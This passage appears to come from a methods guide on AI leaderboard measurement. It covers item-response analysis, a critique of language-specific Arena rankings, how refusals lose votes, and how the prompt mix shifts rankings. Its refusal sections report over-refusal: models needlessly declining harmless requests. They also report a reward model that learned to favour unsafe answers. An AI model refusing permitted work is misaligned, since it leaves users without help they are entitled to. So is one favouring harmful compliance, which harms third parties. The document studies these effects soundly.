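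WinoGrande's reversal rate of 34% matches the rate for random subsets, so it isn't evidence that DIF changed the ranking. The benchmark has only 1,267 questions, the fewest of the five, so a ranking based on a random half of them is noisy. Its DIF was still partly reproducible, since the questions with the most DIF in each half of the models overlapped more than expected by chance. DIF can therefore be real and still have no detectable effect on the ranking.

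Several further checks support the main result but make its size uncertain:

- **Same-family pairs.** In the four affected benchmarks, nearly tied models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random subsets. A question that favours a family shouldn't favour one of its members over another, so something else about the low-DIF questions must explain part of the effect. Pairs from different families showed a further excess of 7 to 18 points. Zheng and Yang added this comparison after the main analysis.
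- **Another way to estimate ability.** With a different fitting method, the excess was still significant in the same four benchmarks, but it ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points. On MMLU it fell from 24.4 to 9.2.
- **Other sets of models.** The excess remained significant in those four benchmarks when Zheng and Yang left out any one family, or changed how they chose models from each uploader.
- **Less informative questions.** Random subsets that also matched how well the questions separate strong models from weak ones left an excess of 14 to 24 points.

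No family gained from the low-DIF questions on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang also had two AI models label 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched ones, and found no type of content that was reliably more common in the high-DIF set. They say the low-DIF questions "do not define a superior measurement construct". The study shows that close rankings depend on the choice of questions, but not which ranking is right.

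The study's design would carry over to votes, but its percentages shouldn't be expected to, because votes have no correct answers and come from different users. An analyst could use votes from one period to choose the reference prompts, rank the models on votes from the next, and compare that ranking with rankings from matched random subsets. The study is also a good reason to report close pairs separately.

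### Check that a flagged difference can affect the ranking

Some kinds of DIF can't change a preference ranking. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied whether exam-style questions become easier or harder in translation. They tested about 100 fairly small models (under 20 billion parameters) on the same 250 math problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and the same 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages (Global MMLU).

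Dhar and colleagues needed reference questions to separate the difficulty of a question from the models' general weakness in a language. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. Among the other questions, an average of 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in Global MMLU became significantly easier or harder relative to English. In Global MMLU, the rate was 69% for Swahili but 21–27% for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. If none of the reference questions shifted in this way, the rate for all of MGSM is about 36%.

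This choice of reference questions has the same limit as purification. The analysis finds only questions whose difficulty changed more or less than that of the reference questions. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, none would stand out, and the analysis would attribute the whole change to the models' weaker Swahili.

The number of flagged questions is also a poor measure of how large the changes are. In Global MMLU, business questions shifted by an average of 1.84 log-odds, compared with 1.66 for science and math questions. Yet the shift was significant for only 33% of the business questions, compared with 45% of the science and math questions. A significance test detects a given shift more easily when the estimates are precise, so a category with many flags may just have more precise estimates.

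For a leaderboard, it matters more that the added difficulty cancels out when a bad translation makes a question harder for both models in a battle. Dhar and colleagues' results suggest that models mostly keep their order across languages. When they chose half of the math problems using results from one language, the models' ranking on that half had a typical correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking in another language. For Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88. So an analyst who finds DIF between languages should next check whether the gaps between models change.

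### Do voters in different languages prefer different models?

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* argues that they do, and that one ranking for everyone is therefore misleading. It analyses 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, from conversations in 116 languages. The main evidence is:

- Opposing votes on the same pair of models cancel 72% of the decisive votes.
- The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about 11% of votes.
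- The first of the top 50 models would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time.
- Separate rankings for each language spread the models much further apart and predicted winners with more confidence.
- Five rankings, chosen from 389 for different languages and tasks, together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

This sounds like strong evidence that voters disagree by language, but most of it would also appear if they all shared one ranking.

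**Cancelled votes.** Bradley-Terry predicts that the weaker model will win some battles. If the stronger model wins 64 of 100 votes, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel out. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, so a 72% cancellation rate is normal for models that far apart, even if the language of the prompt makes no difference.

**Unconfident predictions.** A model needs a 147-point lead to have a 70% chance of winning. The paper acknowledges that Arena often pairs models with similar scores, so even a perfectly accurate ranking would rarely give either model a chance that high. If models given a 60% chance win 60% of the time, the predictions are accurate, and raising them to 90% would make them less accurate.

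**The 53% win rate** comes from a conversion error. First and fiftieth place on Arena's website were 50 points apart. The paper converts that gap to a win rate using powers of e, but Arena's scale uses powers of 10, so the correct win rate is 57%. In the paper's own ranking, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which implies a win rate of 82% with powers of 10, or 66% if the paper's scores are also on a scale based on e. The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, but that depends on the number of votes as well as the win rate. After 10,000 decisive votes, a win rate of 53% would be six standard errors from an even split.

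**Separate rankings by language.** The paper tests each language's ranking on the same votes that produced it, so the results don't show whether the rankings can predict new votes. If they could, they would be the best evidence of disagreement. Some groups have as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so the average model there has about two battles. A model that wins both gets an infinite score unless the analyst penalizes extreme scores, and neither the paper nor its appendix describes a penalty. Even if all 50 voters chose at random, few of their votes would contradict one another, so a ranking could fit most of them almost perfectly. That ranking would have widely spread scores and make confident predictions, but it would predict new votes no better than chance.

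Some models in these groups aren't connected by battles. In the paper's example from Italian creative writing, one Llama model beat a GPT model and OpenAI's o3 beat an Amazon model, but neither of the first two met either of the others. The fit still ranked all four, although votes can't determine which pair is better without a chain of battles linking the two pairs.

The paper compares the language rankings with rankings from random groups of votes, and the scores in the random groups' rankings were less spread out. This would be a good control if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. Rankings by task alone, which each use many more votes, looked much like the global ranking. Overfitting would also produce this difference between language and task rankings, because it affects small groups most.

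A portfolio is a small set of rankings, and it covers a vote if at least one of them gave the actual winner a high enough chance, such as 65%. Coverage can be high even when the rankings are uninformative, because the best ranking for each vote is chosen after the result is known. For example, a portfolio of any ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse covers every vote, since one of the two gives a high chance to whichever model wins, yet it contains no information about voters. Five unrelated rankings with widely spaced scores, each right half the time by chance, would all be wrong on only 1 vote in 32, so they would cover about 97% of votes, which is close to the reported 96%.

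The rankings in the portfolios add to the doubt. One set of five rankings covers at least 95% of votes at the 65% threshold, but those rankings come from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese math, Arabic code and Romanian questions that need specialist knowledge. Most of the votes covered came from people writing in other languages, and there is no obvious reason why an English speaker's vote should follow the preferences of Romanian users. A fair test would assign each vote to a ranking using only the prompt, before looking at the winner.

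These problems don't show that languages agree. Models differ in how well they write Korean or Swahili, and a single ranking could easily hide that. An analyst could test for this by fitting a separate ranking for each language to most of the votes, with a penalty that keeps poorly measured scores close to the global ones, and then comparing the log loss of the language rankings and the global ranking on the remaining votes. Repeating the test with matched random groups would show how much of any improvement comes just from splitting the votes. Until someone reports such a test, the claim that language disagreements make the global ranking largely misleading is unproven.

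### Be careful with estimates from few models

Exam statistics often come from thousands of pupils, but a leaderboard study may have only a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four common fitting tools under 18,000 conditions. The study used results simulated from six real AI benchmarks, so the true abilities and question properties were known. Traditional tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. AI models often fall into clusters of similar ability, so departures from a bell curve are likely to be common.

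Dhar and colleagues fitted the same answers in two ways, and the slope estimates depended much more on the method than the difficulty estimates did. The average correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93 for difficulty but only 0.13 for the slopes. One of the methods had pushed the slopes towards zero.

Adding parameters also made their selection of questions worse. They chose half of each set of Global MMLU questions and checked how well it ranked models left out of the fit. When they chose by difficulty alone, the typical correlation with the full set was 1.00. It fell to 0.83 when they also used slopes, and to 0.69 when they added a guessing parameter, about the same as choosing at random.

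More votes can't make up for having too few models. With 20 models, an analyst has only 20 data points for deciding whether a second trait exists, even if millions of votes measure each one precisely.

To find out what a particular dataset can support, the analyst can generate artificial votes from the common scores, with the same pairs of models and the same number of battles in each category. These votes contain no model-by-category effects, so anything the procedure flags is a false alarm. The analyst should run the whole procedure on perhaps 1,000 such datasets, including purification, because each extra round of testing is another chance for error. If it flags at least one category in 200 of them, a single flag in the real votes is weak evidence. The analyst can then add a second trait of known size to the artificial votes to see how often the procedure detects it. If real users vote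 repeatedly, the artificial votes should be correlated in the same way, or the simulation will produce too few false alarms.

### A checklist for flagged categories

Before treating a flagged category as a distortion, an analyst should:

1. State what the leaderboard should measure, and choose reference prompts for that purpose before seeing scores by category.
2. Purify the reference set one category at a time, then repeat the analysis from a different starting set.
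3. Choose the reference set on one group of votes and test the flagged category on another.
4. Compare the effect of dropping the category with the effect of dropping matched random battles.
5. Confirm that the gaps between models change, rather than just the difficulty of the prompts.
6. Count the false alarms in simulated votes with no real differences.
7. Decide whether the category is a legitimate part of what the leaderboard should measure.

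## Apply the test to prompts that trigger refusals

Refusals probably add a second trait to what a preference leaderboard measures. Good evidence shows that voters penalize refusals and that models differ in how readily they refuse. But the effect on the ranking also depends on whether the models that refuse most are otherwise the strongest, the weakest or neither.

### What a refusal costs in votes

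Pasch ran the refusal classifier described earlier, which separates ethical from technical refusals, on 49,938 single-turn Arena battles between models that are now old. The last two columns of the table exclude ties, and the Elo gaps are rounded to the nearest 10 points.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Share of decisive votes | Equivalent lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
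| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | +20 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | +20 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | −50 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | −180 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | −320 |

Ethical refusals lost more than six times as often as they won. The size of this penalty depends heavily on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5 out of 100, and the deficit shrinks from 320 points to 160. Many of the ties probably come from battles where both models refused. Pasch's figures don't separate ordinary ties from "both are bad" votes, so they don't show how often voters rejected both answers.

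When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of battles and technical refusals 13%. Responses that included an ethical disclaimer but still attempted the task won 27%. Voters seem to mind a missing answer much more than a warning.

Models that refuse often might also be weak in other ways. Pasch therefore used a regression that adjusts for which model answered, the type of answer the opponent gave, the length of both answers and how closely they matched the prompt in meaning. Compared with a normal answer, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. A technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 points and raised the chance of losing by 16. Without the adjustment for which model answered, ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning by 32 points instead of 37, so weak models don't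 explain the drop.

The estimated drop of 37 points is slightly larger than the 36% win rate of normal answers. This is possible because a linear regression can predict win rates below zero. The best interpretation is that an ethical refusal removes nearly all of an answer's chance of winning.

Among ethical refusals, win rates were 9 points higher with an extra standard deviation of length and 1.6 points higher with a closer match to the prompt. Longer refusals may give reasons or suggest alternatives, but Pasch didn't measure either directly.

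### Do voters accept refusals of harmful requests?

Ethical refusals did somewhat better on the 30% of prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied | Share of decisive votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 20% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 11% |

The 4-point difference in win rates is about 3 standard errors if the votes are independent, so it is probably real. Pasch concludes that voters accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate.

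The opponents' behaviour could also produce the difference. Two refusals are about equally unsatisfying, so a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against a normal answer. Opponents probably refuse flagged prompts more often. Suppose that on both kinds of prompt, refusals win 4% of battles against normal answers and 15% against other refusals. They would then win 7% overall if opponents refused 27% of the time and 11% if opponents refused 64% of the time, even though voters were no more forgiving on flagged prompts. Comparing only the battles against normal answers would help separate the two explanations.

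Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by type of harm. Refusals won 15% of battles on illicit requests and 5% on violent ones. But two pairs of rows in this breakdown have identical percentages, possibly because of a copying error, so the differences between types of harm are uncertain.

### Newer votes and newer models

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found the same dislike of refusals without looking for it. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put the features into words, and they used a regression to estimate how each feature related to the votes after adjusting for length.

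The analysis used English prompts with no objectively right answer from two public releases of Arena votes. Of all the features, refusing the user's request had the strongest relationship with the votes, at −31 percentage points. This is the difference between a model's chance of winning when it leans towards refusing and its chance when its opponent does. For two evenly matched models, the chances would be about 35% and 65%.

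That is a milder penalty than Pasch's 14% of decisive votes. One likely reason is that the feature also picks up partial reluctance. It appeared in 16% of pairs, but only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal.

A preference for compliance isn't universal. In HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the difference can't be attributed to the voters' values alone.

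Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, on the Arena votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in its other abilities.

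A different measure makes the penalty look tiny. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model compare the two answers in each of 10,000 Arena battles from mid-2024 and say which one showed more of a given trait. They summarize the relationship between a trait and the votes in one number:

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of battles in which the trait distinguishes the answers

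Agreement beyond chance runs from −1, when voters always choose the answer with less of the trait, to 1, when they always choose the one with more. Strength is this agreement multiplied by how often the trait matters. Refusing had a strength of −0.05, compared with +0.17 for structured formatting. But refusals are rare, so their strength across the whole dataset can be small even if voters strongly dislike them. For example, if exactly one answer refuses in 6% of battles and voters reject it in 90% of those, agreement is −0.8 and strength is about −0.05.

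Findeis and colleagues also gave 500 Arena prompts to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared each answer with one from the older GPT-4o. Every model's strength on refusing was between −0.02 and +0.02, whether the AI annotator was a Gemini or a Claude model. Only 29 of the 5,000 comparisons were missing because a response failed, came back empty or was refused.

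These models evidently refuse ordinary prompts about as often as GPT-4o does. But the researchers had filtered out offensive prompts, so the result is weak evidence about sensitive ones, where refusals are more common. It suggests that inoffensive prompts would make good reference prompts, since differences in willingness to answer hardly affect them. The comparison also doesn't give an absolute refusal rate. To measure that, an analyst would have to run current models on a sample of recent leaderboard prompts, including the sensitive ones.

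### AI judges are more lenient

Some leaderboards use an AI model as the judge instead of human voters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs of answers that Arena users had voted on. The adjusted penalties in the table are percentage-point reductions in win rate, taken from the regression that doesn't adjust for which model answered.

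| | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical refusals that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals that tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Ethical refusals' share of decisive votes | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals' share of decisive votes | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Adjusted penalty for ethical refusals | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Adjusted penalty for technical refusals | 20 | 20 | 29 |

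The rise from 8% to 31% overstates GPT-4o's leniency, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. If the battles that stopped being ties had split evenly, ethical refusals would have won about 19%, so the remaining 12 points of the rise reflect a real difference in judgement.

The leniency applies mainly to ethical refusals. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalized them more. Pasch suggests that the judges are lenient because their developers trained them to value safety. Both judges are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

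Pasch compared judges on the same answers, so the comparison shows that k_c, the second trait's weight in a category, depends on the judge as well as the prompt. Leaderboard operators therefore can't use an AI judge to determine how refusals should be scored, because the judge's own preference affects the scores.

### When a penalty becomes a second trait

A refusal penalty doesn't prove that refusal-prone prompts measure a second trait. In the example below, model A leads B by 50 Elo points on reference prompts, and B leads C by 50. On refusal-prone prompts, a model that refuses wins 10% of decisive votes against one that answers. The models refuse independently of each other, and if both refuse, the battle is a tie. The penalty stays fixed while the refusal rates change.

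| Refusal rates of A, B and C | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 66 | 60 | 126 |
| 30%, 10%, 20% | −25 | 66 | 28 |

If every model refuses equally often, all the gaps shrink to about two-thirds of their usual size, which looks like a lower slope. If weaker models refuse more, the gaps widen by similar proportions, which looks like a higher slope. The order changes only when refusals don't follow the models' strength. The average refusal rate is 20% in all three cases, so they look the same in a study that pools all the models' refusals, as Pasch's main figures do.

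To test for a second trait, an analyst can measure each model's refusal rate r on separate prompts and add it to the formula for refusal-prone battles:

log-odds that A beats B = a(θ_A − θ_B) − k(r_A − r_B)

Here θ is a model's score on the reference prompts, a is the category's slope, and k is the cost of refusing more often. With 20 models and one suspect category, common scores with a slope take 20 parameters, the formula with refusal rates takes 21, and separate scores take 38. Willingness to answer is probably the second trait if two conditions hold:

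- The refusal term clearly improves predictions of held-out votes.
- Separate scores add little more.

If separate scores predict much better, the models also differ on these prompts in some other way, such as medical knowledge.

In the model-by-category effects, models that refuse more than others of similar strength should also do worse on medical, legal and security prompts, with the largest drops where they refuse most. They should show almost no drop on the reference prompts. This pattern should hold across several developers.

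Neither Pasch nor Movva and colleagues ran this test. They measured how voters respond to particular answers, not how each model's score changes on refusal-prone prompts. But Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores after reversing the 1,000 votes, which provides some indirect evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Newer models with high scores tended to fall, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that these models refuse less often.

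The evidence is mixed. If high-scoring models refuse less, refusals mostly widen the existing gaps, as in the third row of the table. But Claude's rise past Gemini looks more like the reversal in the last row.

The size of these shifts is a poor guide to the distortion on a live leaderboard. Reversing a vote assumes that the refusing model should have won, and it moves a model's record about twice as far as dropping the vote would. The method also selects battles based on the models' answers, which exaggerates the effect of refusals. A 50-point shift for a model with a near-even record requires changing the winner in about 7% of its battles. 1,000 reversals could therefore move 16 models that far only if those models averaged fewer than about 2,000 battles each.

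### How much models differ in strictness

Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for marking each answer safe or unsafe, provide evidence about the models themselves. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight such benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. Of the others, OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC covers health, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness.

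The researchers treated each model as an exam taker and each safe answer as a correct one. They fitted the two-parameter IRT formula to every benchmark, which gave each model eight scores. Then they looked for a smaller number of traits that could explain how those scores correlate across the 134 models.

One trait was not enough. It explained 47% of the variation in scores, compared with 69% for two traits and 77% for three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by fitting all the individual prompts at once and predicting the answers of models left out of the fit. A second trait improved the predictions greatly, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little. They regard at least two traits as well established and use three:

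- **Refusal strictness.** Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also refuse more of those in SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89.
- **Truthfulness.** This trait is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm.** This trait comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and its correlation with strictness is 0.65.

The contextual harm trait may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. They searched answers for set phrases in only two of the eight benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, so a model's habitual wording could raise or lower both scores together.

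The most relevant result for leaderboards is that models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones, a problem called over-refusal. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether they refuse harmful ones.

The trade-off is only partial. Squaring those correlations shows that strictness accounts for about half (45–59%) of the variation in over-refusal. Some of the rest may reflect how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

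Models therefore do differ in strictness, so φ_A − φ_B in the second-trait formula is nonzero for many pairs. But the study used purpose-written test prompts with fixed scoring rules and didn't measure general helpfulness, so it can't show whether strict models are stronger or weaker in ordinary battles. An analyst could check by comparing each model's OR-Bench-Hard score with its leaderboard score on reference prompts.

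### Does refusing belong in the score?

When a model needlessly refuses a request, such as one for a lighthearted joke or a way to cheat in a video game, it fails to help the user, and a vote for the other model accurately reflects that failure. Requests like these were common among the unflagged prompts in Pasch's data. Removing every refusal from a leaderboard would hide this fault in overcautious models.

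The case is different when an answer could hurt someone else. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the answer could affect the neighbour, who doesn't get a vote. Arena users choose the answer they prefer, and their votes don't measure what it might do to other people. A model can lose the vote for refusing, even though the neighbour would want it to refuse. Counting that loss as a lack of helpfulness rewards models for being permissive.

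The higher win rate for refusals on flagged prompts is weak evidence that voters consider other people, because refusals still lost about four times as often as they won on those prompts, and the opponents' refusals may explain the improvement. A better defense of the single score is that a leaderboard's operators may choose to measure only what users want and leave safety to other tests. This position is consistent if they say so clearly and readers don't treat the score as a measure of overall quality.

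Refusals of harmful requests aren't always justified either. Refusing to give information that anyone can find in a library may protect nobody. The value of a refusal depends on how much harm it prevents, which neither votes nor moderation flags measure.

Technical refusals raise a separate problem because the answer that beats them may be false. When a model admits that it can't look up today's gold price and its opponent states one, the opponent's answer is more helpful if the price is right but worse than no answer if the price is invented. Pasch's data don't show how often the winning answers were true, so some of the penalty for technical refusals may be a penalty for honesty.

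On balance, a helpfulness score should count a vote against a refusal only when the refusal was needless. As with any category, this split has to be based on the prompts, not the answers.

### Split the prompts by likely harm

Moderation flags miss most refusal-prone prompts, as explained earlier, but they can help divide those that a fixed panel of models has already identified. Combining the panel's results with the flags gives four groups.

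| | Panel models often refuse | Panel models rarely refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not flagged** | Mostly needless refusals, such as declining a harmless joke | Ordinary requests, suitable as reference prompts |
| **Flagged** | Possibly justified refusals, such as declining to help with a burglary | Sensitive requests that models usually fulfil, such as a violent scene in a story |

The analyst can then estimate k, the penalty for refusing more often, separately for flagged and unflagged refusal-prone prompts. If k is high on unflagged prompts, voters are penalizing overcautious models, and a helpfulness score should reflect that. A high k on flagged prompts may be a distortion.

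Models that are strict about harmful requests tend to be strict about harmless ones too, so the same models will probably drop in the rankings in both groups. A strong correlation between the two sets of model-by-category effects therefore wouldn't show that refusals are equally needless in both groups.

Flagged prompts that models rarely refuse are a useful check, because the second trait may be broader than refusing. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual or intimate content, by 14 points. The effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. If permissive models also gain on these prompts, voters are rewarding explicit content as well as willingness to answer.

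The flags need checking by hand because a moderation tool can flag a harmless fight scene and miss a politely worded request for help with fraud. People who haven't seen the answers or votes should read a few hundred prompts from each refusal-prone group and judge whether a full answer would help the user harm someone else. Their judgements would show how well the flags separate the two kinds of refusal, and the analyst could use them to correct the estimates for flagging errors.

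Arena probably has enough votes on flagged prompts for this analysis. If 3% of its 9.2 million votes involve flagged prompts, as in the data up to January 2024, it has about 277,000 such votes. Spread evenly over 427 models, that is about 1,300 battles per model, with a margin of error of about ±19 Elo points before accounting for ties. The margin would be wider for flagged prompts that the panel often refuses, because they account for only some of these votes and produce many ties.

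## Calculate how far the prompt mix moves the ranking

A category that measures a second trait does little harm to the ranking if few battles come from it. Its effect depends on its share of the votes and on how differently the models perform in it, and a short calculation combines the two.

### The overall win rate is a weighted average

Suppose models A and B meet in several prompt categories. If q is a category's share of their decisive votes and P is A's win rate in that category, then:

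A's overall win rate = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + …

The shares add up to 1. They are shares of decisive votes, so a category with many ties counts for less than its share of battles. If 40% of refusal-prone battles and 30% of other battles end in a tie, a refusal-prone category with 10% of the battles supplies about 9% of the decisive votes.

For two models, the usual formula converts this win rate to Elo points. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points. For closely matched models this gives a handy approximation:

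change in A's lead ≈ change in the category's share × (A's lead in the category − A's lead elsewhere)

If A's lead on coding is 50 points larger than its lead elsewhere, raising coding's share by 10 percentage points adds about 5 points to A's overall lead.

### The break-even share

When A leads in category 1 and trails in category 2, some mix of the two makes the models equal. Setting the overall win rate to one half gives the share of category 1 at which that happens:

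break-even share = (0.5 − P₂) / (P₁ − P₂)

An answer below 0 or above 1 means one model leads in both, so no mix of the two categories can change the order. For the earlier pair of models, where A won 55% of ordinary battles and 30% of refusal-prone ones, B takes the lead once refusal-prone prompts account for more than 20% of the votes. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 13% to 27%.

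In a real example, Frick and colleagues used Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which predicts models' scores from the text of a prompt, to predict how often several OpenAI models would beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | Creative writing | Horror stories only | Math | Arithmetic only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 46.5% | 46.9% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| o1 | 53.2% | 54.1% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
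| ChatGPT-4o | 60.6% | 62.4% | 51.9% | 44.5% |

In a mix of creative writing and math, o1-mini beats GPT-4o overall once math exceeds 3.5 / 13.5, or about 26%, of the prompts. The larger o1 beats GPT-4o in both categories, so it has no break-even share. ChatGPT-4o also beats GPT-4o in both, but within math it trails on arithmetic. In a mix of creative writing and arithmetic, it would fall behind GPT-4o once arithmetic exceeded 66%.

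These predictions are from 2025. By 22 November 2026, this version of GPT-4o had dropped to 236th on Arena's leaderboard and o1-mini to 248th.

Two current models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, show the same pattern. Both scored 1,502 overall on that date, but Fable 5.2 led by 33 points in Arena's creative writing ranking, and Fable 5.1 led by 21 points in the math ranking.

Creative writing accounts for 16% of Arena's votes, and Fable 5.2's 33-point lead over Fable 5.1 in that category means it should win about 55% of them. Since the two models are level overall, Fable 5.2 should win only about 49% of the rest. Doubling creative writing's share would put Fable 5.2 about 6 points ahead, and removing creative writing would put Fable 5.1 ahead by about as much.

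This assumes that both models' votes follow Arena's overall mix. The gaps are also uncertain. If each model had 20,000 votes, the margin of error would be about ±17 points on the creative writing gap and ±24 on the math gap, so the math lead could be due to chance.

### With more than two models, pairings matter too

With many models, a single score per model usually can't reproduce every pair's overall win rate, even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right within each category. This is because the average of several of the formula's S-shaped curves generally isn't another curve of the same kind.

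Frick and colleagues therefore look for the scores that come closest, meaning the ones with the lowest average log loss over the prompts and pairs of models. These scores predict the correct total number of wins for each model:

sum over opponents of (battles × predicted win rate) = sum over opponents of (battles × actual win rate)

The number of battles against each opponent appears on both sides of the equation, so the best scores depend on how often each pair of models met. In the next example, half the votes between each pair are on writing prompts and half are on coding prompts.

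| | Writing | Coding | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| A beats C | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B beats C | 50% | 92% | 71% |

B narrowly beats A head to head, but A does better against C. The pooled ranking depends on which result gets more weight.

| Battles between A and B | Between A and C | Between B and C | Pooled result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | B leads A by 15 points |
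| 33% | 33% | 33% | B leads A by 3 points |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | A leads B by 15 points |

The prompt mix is the same in all three rows. Weighting votes by how rarely the site shows each pair, as Chiang and colleagues do, produces the middle row however often the site actually showed each pair. But the result still depends on which models are on the list. Adding a second model that performs exactly like C would put A 5 points ahead of B.

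In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to Bradley-Terry rankings, that duplicating a model can change the order of the others. They also point out that a single score fixes the weights of users and tasks without anyone choosing them.

Switching to another formula doesn't necessarily help. Khalaf and colleagues examine the maximal lottery, which picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no model would beat the pick more than half the time on average. In their example, model 1 beats both rivals 80% of the time on English prompts. On Spanish prompts, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1, each 80% of the time. Their figures imply that with 51% English prompts, the lottery always picks model 1. With 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

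### Why averaging category scores gives a different answer

Frick and colleagues preferred to average win rates rather than average each model's category scores, weighted by each category's share of prompts, because a model can raise its average score without winning more often.

| | Share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 10% | 95% | 511 |
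| Everything else | 90% | 44% | −42 |
| Average of win rates | 100% | 49.1% | −6 |
| Average of scores | 100% | – | 13 |

A loses most of the battles, but averaging the scores puts it ahead. As A's win rate in translation approached 100%, its lead there would grow without limit, though it would gain few extra wins. With smaller gaps, the methods give nearly the same result. In the first section's example of writing and coding, A led by 28 points with the 80:20 mix, and averaging the scores would have given 27.

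### What refusals cost in Elo points

The same arithmetic converts refusals into Elo points. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A refuses a share f of prompts that B answers. Assume that A wins 10% of the decisive votes when it refuses, which is close to Pasch's figure of 14% for ethical refusals against all kinds of answer. Then:

A's overall win rate = 0.5 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f = 0.5 − 0.4f

The last column repeats the calculation with a win rate of 35%, in line with the milder penalty that Movva and colleagues found.

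| Share of decisive votes in which only A refuses | A's overall win rate | A's deficit in Elo points | Deficit if refusals win 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 49.2% | 6 | 2 |
| 5% | 48% | 14 | 5 |
| 10% | 46% | 28 | 10 |

A model would reach the first row by refusing a third of the prompts in a category that supplies 6% of the votes.

Six points is a lot near the top of Arena. Among the first 15 models on 22 November, the average gap between neighbours was 2.4 points, and half the gaps were 1 point or less. The only gaps larger than 6 points were between first and second place (7 points) and between second and third (8 points).

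Those scores include ties, which pull models' scores closer together, whereas the refusal calculation uses only decisive votes. Arena's ranking without ties is a fairer comparison. Its top ten span 36 points, compared with 29 in the corresponding ranking with ties. The fourth-place model has 1,526 points. Losing 6 points would bring it level with seventh place, and losing 14 would put it below tenth.

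That model has a margin of error of ±8 points, and Arena considers any rank from 3rd to 11th plausible for it. A 2% refusal difference would therefore be hard to see in its score. But collecting more votes shrinks the margin of error without reducing the refusal penalty.

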